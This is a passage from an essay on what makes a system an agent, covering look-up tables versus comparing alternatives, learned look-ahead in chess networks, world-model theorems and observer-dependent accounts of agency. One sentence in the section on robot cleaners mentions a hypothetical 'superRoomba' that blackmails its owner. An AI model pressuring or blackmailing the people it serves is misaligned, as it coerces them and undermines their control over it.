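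*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, describes a test of intentionality that Chiappetta and Mahari based on American case law and philosophical writing about intent. Part of the test scores a system's purpose by checking whether it keeps to a stable goal when its instructions are ambiguous or somebody tries to divert it. Systems that have no representation of a goal and are purely reactive score 0, the lowest level. A pebble would score 0. AlphaGo's policy network might too, if nobody could find a goal represented in it, although Orseau and colleagues chose it as their example of something we should describe as an agent.

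## Look-up tables, reflexes and the reason to build in alternatives

A printed card with the right entries can steer a toy mouse as well as any comparison of alternatives could, and AlphaGo's policy network plays good Go without looking ahead. Salamon defined CSAs to ask why anyone would build a system that compares alternatives if one that doesn't would behave identically. Her outline contains part of an answer.

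### When only the policy matters

She imagined designing an agent called Joe to go out into the world and earn something of value for his designer. If we know nothing about Joe's world, the best design might be a bundle of wires that doesn't choose anything but happens to have useful physical effects.

Salamon then added what she called the policy-equivalence assumption, which is that Joe's actions and his policy can have effects, but nothing else about his wiring makes a difference. His policy can have effects because others may respond to what he would have done in different circumstances, as the predictor in Newcomb's problem does. His designer can therefore give him any computation that produces the same policy without changing the results. A designer who can work out what Joe should do can build that reasoning into him.

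This shows that a CSA would do no harm, but not that it would help. Joe would earn just as much if his designer stored the best policy in him as a table. Salamon accepted this and concluded that a CSA is the better design only when computation is scarce. Her example was a program that plays chess against its designer. To store a policy in advance, the designer would have to prepare a reply to every move she might make. A program that works out its replies during the game only has to answer the moves she actually makes.

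But because computation is scarce, Joe's wiring matters in ways other than through his policy. A commenter pointed out that an agent has to decide quickly enough to act at all, and that this limit doesn't seem very different from any other way an algorithm can influence the outcome. So the case for a CSA depends on the policy-equivalence assumption being nearly but not exactly true. If it were exactly true, neither thinking nor a look-up table of any size would use up resources.

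If the assumption is badly wrong, a CSA may be a poor design. Salamon's example was a world where the heat from an agent's computation matters as much as the actions it chooses. She thought this might describe a distant future in which computers run close to the physical limits of efficiency. A more ordinary case is a negotiator whose face shows every offer he is considering. He might do better to choose a rule beforehand and stick to it.

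### The price of a table

Suppose a machine has 20 sensors that each read 0 or 1. A table with an action for every combination of readings needs 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 rows. With 40 sensors it needs 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. An engineer who filled in one row a second would finish the first table in 12 days and the second in about 35,000 years.

Comparing alternatives takes work too. Suppose the machine has four possible actions, and finding the best one requires estimating the result of each. Whoever fills in the table makes four estimates for every row, while a CSA makes four for every decision it faces.

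| | 20 sensors | 40 sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates to fill in the table | 4.2 million | 4.4 trillion |
| Estimates by a CSA that makes 10,000 decisions | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Estimates by a CSA that makes 10 million decisions | 40 million | 40 million |

With 20 sensors and 10 million decisions, the table needs less computation, because the CSA keeps solving the same problems. A thermostat is in this position, since it faces the same few situations for years. A table is also better when there is no time to make four estimates, as when someone touches a hot stove.

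Few designers write out every row. If many rows have the same action for the same reason, one rule can replace them. For example, "If the first sensor reads 1, stop" covers half the table. A programmer who commented on Salamon's definition usually worked this way, and couldn't recall ever writing code that collected possible steps, evaluated them and carried out the best one. But choosing a dessert meant thinking of what was in the fridge and the cupboards, then considering what would taste best and what needed using up. The programmer concluded that we can leave the "coulds" out of a program only if we can list the actions and the relevant distinctions ahead of time.

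### A chess player that only follows rules

SilasBarta asked how a chess computer could play well without being a CSA. He imagined one that gets its move directly from the position, using rules such as "if there is a bishop here and more than three pawns between here and there, move the knight". He argued that for these rules to be any good, some other process must have found a lot of regularity in the game and expressed it compactly. That process would have had to interact with the game, so the rules would implicitly contain the results of earlier simulations.

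He suggested that people are mostly like this too. Many responses arose during evolution, and the ones that worked survive in us as heuristics. People often react too fast for their brains to have represented several responses, evaluated them and compared the results. He also mentioned experiments in which researchers could predict what someone would do, and the person afterward gave a plausible but unrelated reason for doing it. He asked whether Salamon would call such a system a CSA.

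By her definition, the rule-following player is not a CSA, because it has no list of alternatives and no payoffs. If a searching program produced the rules, that program was a CSA. Kenton and colleagues would count the player together with its maker, but the player itself still makes no comparison. With a reflex, there may never have been a CSA, since evolution isn't one either. People pull their hands off hot stoves because animals that pulled away from harm left more descendants than animals that didn't.

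Habits, by contrast, can begin with a comparison of alternatives. A woman who moves to a new town might try two routes to work and settle on the quicker one. A year later she drives it without thinking about the other. By then she is following a stored rule, but the rule came from her own comparison, and she will compare routes again if the road is closed. It therefore seems better to apply the term to particular decisions than to whole people. SilasBarta accepted that people sometimes compare alternatives, but he thought it was an art they had to work at.

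If he is right, Salamon has less evidence that CSAs are useful, since she inferred this from how common they are. Another commenter doubted that her examples were independent. If the structure evolved only once, and people then wrote programs that imitate their own thinking, her examples count as one success rather than several.

### Strong play without search

SilasBarta's rule-following player now exists, although its rules are millions of numbers that no one wrote by hand. Leela Chess Zero, a leading open-source chess program, normally combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The network has a policy output, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value output, which estimates who will win. If we turn off the search and always play the most probable move, the program chooses its move directly from the position.

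In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network of this kind on games that Leela played against itself, using a search that examined about 600 positions for each move. The network learned to predict the moves that the search favored, so its rules contain the results of earlier simulations, as SilasBarta said they would have to. Monroe and colleagues also found that the strength of the searching player mattered far more than the type of network inside it.

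They tested two ways of choosing a move. One plays the most probable move. The other evaluates the position after each legal move and plays the move that leads to the best one. Ratings are on the Elo scale, where a higher number means a stronger player.

| How the player chooses | Elo | Puzzles solved | Calculations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable move | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
| Best position after trying each legal move | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 billion |

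Monroe and colleagues call both players searchless because neither explores a tree of continuations. But the player that tries each legal move is a CSA. Comparing the moves takes 20 times as much computation and raises that player's rating by 92 points, so it would score about 63% against the other player.

The best-known searchless player is also a CSA, because it chooses by evaluating every legal move. Google DeepMind trained this network, which has 270 million parameters, in 2024, and it reached a blitz rating of 2895 on the chess website Lichess, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). People cite it as an example of grandmaster-level chess without search. However, *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) notes that a searchless network's rating can vary by some 600 points depending on whether it plays people or other programs. In the comparison by Monroe and colleagues,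 DeepMind's network is rated 2299, below the player that takes the most probable move.

Looking further ahead can add much more than 92 points. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program whose network has a rating of 1658 on its own and 3251 with 100,000 searches per move, which take less than five seconds on a good graphics card. By the usual formula, the network alone would score about one point in 10,000 games against the full program. The returns diminish, and the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points. But the program has the advantage Salamon described, because it uses all of its search time on the current position.

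### Signs of look-ahead inside a network

A policy network might do something like a search internally, even if nobody programmed it to. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, gave the first evidence that Leela's network does this. They used puzzles with a single winning line and looked for traces of the player's second move, the one after the opponent's reply. The network has a separate set of numbers for each square of the board, and the numbers for the square where the second move would land had an unusually large effect on its choice of first move.

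*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found similar effects up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves, though they were weak at that distance. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which the network was about equally likely to start either of two good lines. When he replaced the numbers for one line's first square with numbers from an altered position, the network became more likely to play the other line. The same often happened when he did this to the square where that line's later move would land. This is what we would expect if the network were weighing the two lines against each other, but Cruz acknowledges that he can't tell whether it is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

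Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke down a Leela network's computation into features, small components that each respond to something specific, such as a rook guarding a square. For each position, they found the features that most influenced each of the network's two most probable moves. The two sets overlapped by only 7% on average, so the network seems to process its candidate moves largely separately.

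In one position, White could checkmate by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen. Lin and colleagues copied the feature for "the opponent's rook guards this square" to h7, although no rook guarded it. The probability of the mating move fell from 29% to 9%. This resembles changing the payoff stored in a creature's memory to see whether it moves differently, except that the number they changed represented whether a rook guarded h7, which determines what would happen if White took the pawn.

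Even without this interference, the network ranked the mating move second, behind a quieter capture that it gave 36%. It would therefore have missed a checkmate in one move. A program that tried each legal move and checked for mate would have found it.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found many failures like this. Leela's network has 15 layers, and they worked out which move it would choose if it stopped after each one. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer favored the winning move but the final output was different. The tests for look-ahead gave much the same results on these puzzles as on the ones the network solved, so look-ahead still worked. The failures came from the last layers, which favored safe moves, while the winning line involved a sacrifice in 87% of the puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues weakened the preference for safety, the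 network solved 72% of them.

Comparing alternatives would have helped here. In 97% of these puzzles, the network's own value output scored the position after the winning move higher than the one after the move the network chose. Sandmann and colleagues also ran the search that Leela uses in training, and 93% of its visits went to the winning move. They think these positions probably never came up in training. The network's stored rules favored the kind of caution that made sense in ordinary games, whereas a search could have examined the position on the board.

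It is therefore hard to say whether Leela's policy network is a CSA. In some positions it seems to compare alternatives by where they lead, and its choice depends on the result. In the puzzles it gets wrong, it may make the same comparison but then play a move other than the one the comparison favors, whereas the definition requires the comparison to determine the action.

### Why a capable agent must contain a model

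Two theorems from Google DeepMind show that some kinds of competence require a model of the world, however a system is built. In these theorems, a world model is a set of probabilities for how one thing leads to another. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) criticizes the loose use of the term for anything from video generators to learned simulators.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider an agent that still does well when someone interferes with its surroundings. Suppose the agent wins a prize for guessing how a bent coin will land, and we don't know the coin's probability of heads, p. We tell the agent that, with probability m, we will turn the coin to tails before anyone looks. The chance of heads is then (1 − m)p, so "heads" is the better guess only while (1 − m)p is more than ½. This lets us find p just by watching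 the agent's guesses. If it switches to "tails" when m reaches 0.2, then 0.8p = 0.5, so p is 0.625.

The proof uses many such switching points to work out the probabilities of everything that affects the agent's success, and which things cause which. The theorem requires that the agent do well under every intervention of this kind, including random mixtures of them, that its decision not affect the surroundings it is deciding about, and that the best decision depend on those surroundings. It holds for almost all problems that meet these conditions, and an agent that is slightly worse than optimal still yields an approximate model. Richens and Everitt assume that someone tells the agent what has changed. This makes the result stronger, because adapting to an unannounced change is at least as hard.

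In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) vary the goal instead of the surroundings. They assume a world with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, where the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal of up to n steps, and its chance of achieving that goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so an agent with δ = 0 is optimal.

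The icy floor shows how the proof works. Suppose the mouse can walk back to the middle and try again, and we want to know how often a move to the right actually ends on the right. (The answer is 75%, but we aren't supposed to know that.) We set the mouse a goal that it can reach in either of two ways:

- step left first, then end up on the right in at most k of its next ten moves to the right
- step right first, then end up on the right in more than k of them

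The first step commits the mouse, so it shows which of these is more likely to succeed. If k is 7, "more than 7" has a 53% chance and the mouse steps right. If k is 8, "at most 8" has a 76% chance and it steps left. The mouse switches at k = 8, so the middle result is 8 out of 10, a rough estimate of 75%. With 100 moves, it switches at exactly 75.

In general, if the true probability is P, the error in our estimate is at most

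√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.75, this gives the following limits.

| Steps in the longest goals (n) | Optimal agent | At least half the best chance | At least a tenth of the best chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

An agent that does poorly at very long goals must therefore contain as good a model as an optimal agent that can handle only shorter goals. Richens and colleagues also tried the method on trained agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still fell at about the expected rate as the agents mastered longer goals.

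*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see everything and agents that act partly at random. An agent can't avoid learning about its world by randomizing if it achieves more than half the best possible chance of success.

### A model without a comparison

"Contain" has a weak meaning in these theorems. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. A huge table listing the best action for every goal in every situation would meet the conditions of the theorem, and we could extract the probabilities from it by asking about one goal after another. But the table would contain the model only as a lock contains information about its key, because choosing an action would just mean looking up an entry.

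A system can therefore contain a model without considering alternatives. It can also consider alternatives even if we can't extract a model from it by this method. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about what happens immediately after its next action, we can't learn anything definite about any of the probabilities from its policy. If such a mouse goes right, we learn that right is at least as good as left, but not whether going right works 60% of the time or 95%. The mouse might still have compared two estimates before it moved.

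The theorems exclude the pebble, which slides the same way whatever goal we set it. They also show how quickly a look-up table becomes impossible once a system has to handle many goals. Ten moves to the right can turn out in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different ways, and any set of those outcomes could count as success, which makes 2¹⁰²⁴ possible goals, or about 10³⁰⁸. Cifuentes shows that the theorem applies even if an agent is good at only a much smaller set of goals, but that set still grows exponentially with the length of the goals.

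Nobody can prepare an answer to each of these in advance, so a general agent has to work out at least some of its answers when it receives the goal. If it has a model, the obvious method is to predict each action's outcome and take the action with the best one. No one has proved that this is the only method, and the experiments on Leela's network show how hard it can be to tell which method a trained system uses.

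## Accepting a line that depends on the observer or has degrees

Most of these tests left the observer to decide something, such as which goals to consider or what to call the policy. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is unavoidable, because nobody can measure a system's agency without first adopting a reference frame, a set of choices about what to count. On this view, SilasBarta is right that a pebble can qualify as an agent, but only for an observer who has made certain choices.

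### Four conditions and four choices

Abel and colleagues start from an account of agency that they take largely from Xabier Barandiaran and his co-authors. A system is an agent if it meets four conditions:

1. It has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings.
2. It is the source of its own actions.
3. It has a goal.
4. It adjusts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal.

Salamon's definition asks for more, because a system could meet all four conditions without comparing any alternatives.

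The physicist Niels Bohr used the example of a person holding a stick to show why boundaries are difficult to draw. We may count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, we can draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network or around only the last few layers. The choice affects which policy is best, because whatever we leave outside the boundary becomes part of the program's environment.

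Abel and colleagues illustrate the second condition with a wall and a bird. A wall hit by a wrecking ball doesn't seem to act when it falls, because the energy came from the ball and its operator, but a bird does seem to act when it flaps its wings. However, we have to decide which possible causes to consider before we can trace an action to its source, and Kenton and colleagues had already found that choosing different variables can change the verdict.

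Goals are too easy to attribute. A broken thermostat that always calls for 20°C could have the goal of setting the room to 20°C. A rock could have the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. To dismiss these goals as meaningless, we need a principle that separates them from meaningful ones, but Abel and colleagues say the choice of principle is arbitrary.

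Whether a system meets the fourth condition depends on which changes we count as adjustments. As with the toy mouse and its printed card, a program with a fixed rule counts as adapting if we look at its outputs but not if we look at the rule.

### The stuck thermostat and the rolling rock

To see how much these choices matter, suppose two observers both draw the boundary around the rock and start watching when it is at the top of the hill. The generous observer accepts any goal that fits and counts any response to an input as an adjustment. The strict observer accepts a goal only if it predicts more than a mechanical description does, and counts only changes in the rule connecting inputs to outputs as adjustments.

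| System | Generous observer | Strict observer |
|---|---|---|
| Rock rolling down a hill | Agent | Not an agent |
| Working thermostat | Agent | Not an agent |
| Thermostat stuck at 20°C | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| Person learning to drive | Agent | Agent |

The generous observer has to call the rock adaptive because its path changes with the slope of the ground. The stuck thermostat sends the same signal at every temperature, so no observer can call it adaptive. A third observer could draw the boundary around the thermostat and its owner, who will call an electrician when the house gets cold. That larger system does adapt, but it is a different system, and Abel and colleagues accept that one might see the choice of boundary as just a choice of which agent to talk about.

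The two observers disagree about the rock and the working thermostat but agree about the other two. This is consistent with what Abel and colleagues say about the separate conditions. They claim that nearly all agents have several plausible boundaries, and that the verdict on goals depends on the frame in nearly all cases. They claim that the verdict on adaptation depends on the frame for "many" systems, and the verdict on the source of action for at least some.

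The argument supports their conclusion if the conclusion means that every measurement of agency relies on some choices, but not if it means that every verdict would change under different choices. For example, the number of people in a house may depend on whether the porch counts as part of the house, but someone standing in the kitchen is in the house either way.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They leave a mathematical definition of a frame and a formal proof to later work. They also do not settle how to choose a frame, though they suggest that Dennett's standard of usefulness might become a rule for choosing one.

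### Where the explanation starts

The physicist Rovelli (2020) gives the observer an even larger role. In *Agency in Physics*, he holds that an agent is whatever we treat as the start of a chain of events because we aren't interested in what came before. Compressing a gas heats it, whether a person pushes a piston or wind drives air down a mountainside. If we care only about the gas, we can call either the person or the wind an agent. A meteorite is likewise an agent for someone who studies only the surface of the Moon.

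So a pebble that breaks a window is an agent until somebody asks who threw it.

Rovelli knows that people usually mean more than this, and he distinguishes several kinds of agent. The meteorite is an external agent. A computer that controls a door is an internal agent, because its behavior comes from complex workings that we could reconstruct. A man deciding whether to open the door is an independent agent, because his workings are too complex for us to reconstruct. A chess computer is an internal agent too, although it is the clearest example of a could/should/would agent. If scientists learned to reconstruct the man's decisions, he would presumably become an internal agent without any change in how he decides.

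Rovelli also offers a physical model of choosing. A hot body occasionally touches one of N cold bodies at random and passes it some heat. Until the heat spreads, one cold body is warmer than the others, so the contact has selected one of N possibilities and produced log₂ N bits of information. By the second law of thermodynamics, the information can't exceed the increase in entropy, so no choice is possible if everything is at the same temperature.

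For example, suppose a hot pebble falls into one of eight bowls of cold water side by side. For a while, a thermometer will show which bowl it fell into, which is 3 bits of information. If the pebble weighs 10 grams and cools from 80°C to 20°C, total entropy rises by about 0.15 joules per kelvin. Three bits require only about 3 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, so the pebble's fall easily meets the entropy requirement for a choice in Rovelli's model. Rovelli designed the model to explain why agents affect the future and not the past, which doesn't require agents to compare alternatives, so the model can't distinguish choosing a bowl from falling into one.

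### A model, however small

In *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023) object that if everything that interacts is an agent, we might as well just talk about interaction. They define an agent as a system that processes information, models its surroundings and uses the model in later interactions. Any sorting of inputs into categories counts as a model. But the system must be able to vary in more than one way, and it must have some internal organization and a connection between what it has stored and what it does next.

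This is meant to exclude some systems that Rovelli admits, such as a particle with no parts. But Barzegar and colleagues allow that a single electron could be an agent if it sorted its interactions by its position and spin. An atom can be an agent if we regard it as a collection of particles, but not if we regard it as a single thing. They acknowledge that calling an electron an agent is counterintuitive, and describe their account as "eminently perspectival".

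This threshold seems too low to exclude the pebble. If frost cracks a pebble one winter, the crack affects where the pebble will break the next winter. Barzegar and colleagues might reply that a crack doesn't sort anything into categories, but they would then have to explain how an electron does.

They also describe higher levels of agency, which are more helpful. At the lowest level, a system only sorts its inputs. At the next, its models affect one another through feedback. Above that, it stores patterns from its past and weights them differently when it responds to something new. The most complex systems construct situations they have never encountered and use them to predict what would happen.

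Salamon's alternatives and predicted results appear only at this last stage. So someone could let SilasBarta call a pebble or even an electron an agent and still ask, as Salamon does, why a designer would build a system that imagines what it could do.

### Ever better robot cleaners

If agency has levels, it may have no sharp lower limit. One commenter on *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* imagined a "betterRoomba" between the ordinary robot cleaner and the superRoomba that blackmails its owner. The betterRoomba has a sensor for the force on its wheels, and it stops when somebody picks it up because the sensor registers no force. It doesn't need beliefs or desires to do this. But we can imagine a continuous series of slightly better machines leading from it to the superRoomba, so the commenter concluded that having beliefs and values is also a matter of degree.

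It is hard to name the first machine in the series that has beliefs, but that doesn't mean the series starts with a machine that has a few. Similarly, noon isn't night to any degree, even though there is no exact moment when evening becomes night.

A series of machines can also improve smoothly while their internal workings change abruptly. An engineer could keep adding sensors and rules to the betterRoomba without ever making it compare two actions. The first model that estimates how much dirt it would collect on each of two routes, and takes the better one, does something no earlier model did. The engineer could introduce even this gradually, by having the machine compare routes in one decision out of a thousand, then one in a hundred. We could then measure how much of a machine's behavior comes from comparing alternatives, an amount that is zero for a pebble.

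Other graded accounts measure different things. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, argue that the degree of agency depends on how many structures are nested inside the agent and how deeply. They also think that determinism wouldn't undermine agency. *A Matter of Time* (2026) distinguishes four conditions in living things:

- autonomy, in which a system rebuilds the parts that keep it going
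- goal-directedness, in which it tends to keep itself viable
- agency, in which it anticipates events and adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings
- open-endedness, in which it changes the standards and measurements that define its future survival

The theory places systems in a partial order, which, unlike a single scale, allows two systems to differ without either ranking above the other. A bacterium repairs itself but probably doesn't compare moves, while a chess program compares moves but can't repair itself. To say which is more of an agent, we would first have to decide how much each ability counts.

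### Two kinds of free energy

Another theory that applies to simple and complex systems alike is the free energy principle, which describes agents as minimizing a quantity called variational free energy. This quantity measures how badly a belief fits a model and an observation:

F = Σ q(s) · ln [ q(s) / p(o, s) ].

Here o is what the system observes, s is a possible state of the world, p(o, s) is the model's joint probability of o and s, and q(s) is the system's belief that the world is in state s. Suppose that in a mouse's model, cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the smell comes from the side with the cheese 80% of the time. The mouse smells cheese on the right. If it now gives the right-hand side a probability of 0.8, as Bayes's rule requires, F is 0.69. If it stays at 0.5 or becomes certain that the cheese is on the right, F is 0.92, so in this example being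 overconfident raises F as much as being underconfident.

SilasBarta's planet was supposed to minimize chemical free energy, which is different from variational free energy. Chemical free energy is measured in joules and falls when ice melts in a warm room, while variational free energy is a pure number. They share a name because both formulas are an energy term minus an entropy term. Chemists can measure chemical free energy without attributing beliefs to the ice, but calculating variational free energy requires assigning the system a model and a belief. So a reaction that lowers its chemical free energy isn't thereby an agent in the sense of the free energy principle.

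A version of the pebble objection also applies to the principle. Horibe and Suzuki (2025) point out in *Agency at the Interface* that the principle lets us interpret even simple feedback systems as reasoning by Bayes's rule, using a model that comes from the observer, not the system.

One response is to separate things that merely persist from things that model the results of their own actions. A pebble lasts because stone is hard. An observer could credit it with a belief about the temperature, but nothing in it represents what would happen if it rolled left instead of right. An animal that chooses a path by where it leads must have some representation of this kind. The distinction is useful, but it restates Salamon's "would", and we still have to find out whether a given system has such a model.

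### Does relative mean arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues repeatedly call the observer's choices arbitrary, but their term "reference frame" suggests a comparison with physics, where a quantity can be relative without being a matter of taste. If a passenger walks forward at 1 m/s in a train traveling at 30 m/s, her velocity is 1 m/s relative to the train and 31 m/s relative to the track. Both figures are correct, but nobody can choose 12 m/s just because they prefer it. All observers also agree that she gets one meter closer to the dining car every second.

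Velocity depends on the reference frame, but observers who use the same frame should agree on it. Similarly, observers who make the same choices about boundaries, causes, goals and adaptation should agree on whether a thermostat is an agent. If they disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

The comparison with velocity is weaker in other respects. A passenger can convert one velocity into another by adding or subtracting 30 m/s, but Abel and colleagues offer no rule for converting verdicts about agency between frames. The list of choices that define a frame may also be incomplete, because Jørgensen and colleagues found that a group can count as a single agent under one standard of rationality but not under another.

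Some frames for agency are also better than others, whereas the laws of motion work equally well from the train and from the track. The generous observer's frame counts nearly everything that responds to a push as an agent, so we learn very little about a thing when that observer calls it one. Abel and colleagues may mean only that nothing in the system forces us to use a particular frame. That would not make all frames equally good, and if they were equally good, Abel and colleagues wouldn't need to look for principles for choosing one.

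*a phylogeny of agents*, a forum post from 2025, takes up their argument and makes a similar point about ants. An economist may see an ant colony as a market in which chemical trails act as prices. A biologist may see a single organism, and a cognitive scientist a system that stores memories in its trails. According to the post, each field developed its description to solve a different prediction problem, so these are not arbitrary preferences.

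A commenter objected that no ant pays another, and that the ants behave the same way whatever an observer imagines. He compared the descriptions to the clusters people see in a perfectly regular grid of dots. The reply was that seeing clusters doesn't help anyone predict anything, while the economist's mathematics does. This seems right. The train also runs the same way whichever frame the passenger uses, and her velocity is still a fact. But the comparison holds only if the economist can make successful predictions, such as where the ants will go when somebody blocks a trail.

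In another forum discussion, a commenter argued that disagreement about what counts as an agent doesn't make agency subjective. People once disagreed about whether heat was a motion, a gas or a liquid, and physicists eventually found the answer. But whether an object is "hot" depends on who is touching it. The commenter expected agency to be like heat, though it might turn out to be several properties that we now treat as one.

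*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* makes a more pessimistic argument, replacing the cheese-seeking mouse with a "cheese-craving stone". The stone can't move, so its behavior is both the best available to it and exactly what we would expect from chance. MacDermott and colleagues' score handles this case by giving zero for a goal that the system can't affect.

A mouse next to a black hole is a less clear case, because it ends up in the same place whichever way it runs. Whether it counts as goal-directed may depend on how we formalize its options. It is also unclear whether an ordinary mouse wants this piece of cheese, any piece of cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The paper concludes that a score for goal-directedness measures only how well a formal model fits a system, though we can still be right or wrong about the fit.

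### Who draws the observer's boundary?

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* raises a different problem. If a system needs an outside agent to separate it from its surroundings, that agent needs another to do the same for it, and so on without end.

A frame in physics is a set of coordinates, and nobody has to be there to use it. The train would move at 30 m/s relative to the track even if it were empty. Similarly, a frame for agency can be a list of conditions that a system meets whether or not anyone checks. The regress is a problem only for someone who thinks a system becomes an agent when another agent treats it as one.

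Horibe and Suzuki look for distinctions that the system makes itself. Scientists often summarize many details in a few quantities, such as the temperature of a gas, and Horibe and Suzuki argue that living things do this too. When the bacterium *E. coli* gets warmer, it turns down its respiration genes before the oxygen runs out. If warmth stops being a sign of low oxygen, the bacteria can evolve to weaken the connection between warmth and these genes. Horibe and Suzuki take this as evidence that the connection belongs to the bacterium's own organization and not just to an observer's description.

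The example shows something inside the bacterium that a rolling stone lacks. But observers still have to discover which internal quantities matter, as Horibe and Suzuki acknowledge. And because evolution changes the connection, an individual bacterium may have no more choice about it than we have about a reflex. Horibe and Suzuki's scale separates living things, which generate their own goals, from artificial systems, whose goals come from outside. A chess program would therefore rank below a bacterium even though the program compares alternatives. The scale may be a good measure of whose goal a system pursues, but it doesn't answer Salamon's question.

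### Readings that converge

If frames matter, we can ask how much they matter for a particular system. One way to find out is to check whether different interpretations of the system converge. A commenter on Salamon's outline suggested that they would for a person but not for a rock.

Suppose two interpreters want to know how much of a man's motivation for working is money and how much is love of the job. One starts by guessing that money accounts for 20%, and the other guesses 90%. They examine his brain and behavior, which support a figure of 60%, and in each round they move their estimates halfway toward it. After five rounds they are at 59% and 61%. If they start with the same two guesses and try to divide a rock's motives between reaching the valley and getting away from the summit, nothing they find will favor either figure, and they will stay at 20% and 90%.

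This would explain how a system's agency could depend on the observer in principle but hardly at all in practice. It would also give us a matter of degree that we could measure, namely how far apart many interpreters finish when they are given different starting points.

The reading that interpreters agree on must also help them predict something, because they might all agree on the empty reading that the rock wants to obey the laws of physics.

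Interpretations of a person may not all converge either. An interpreter who assumes that Armstrong and Mindermann's healthy man is trying to ruin his health could keep that reading forever by treating everything the man does as a mistake. We could rule out that reading by assuming that people are usually competent at getting what they want, but no comparable assumption would let us work out what a rock wants.
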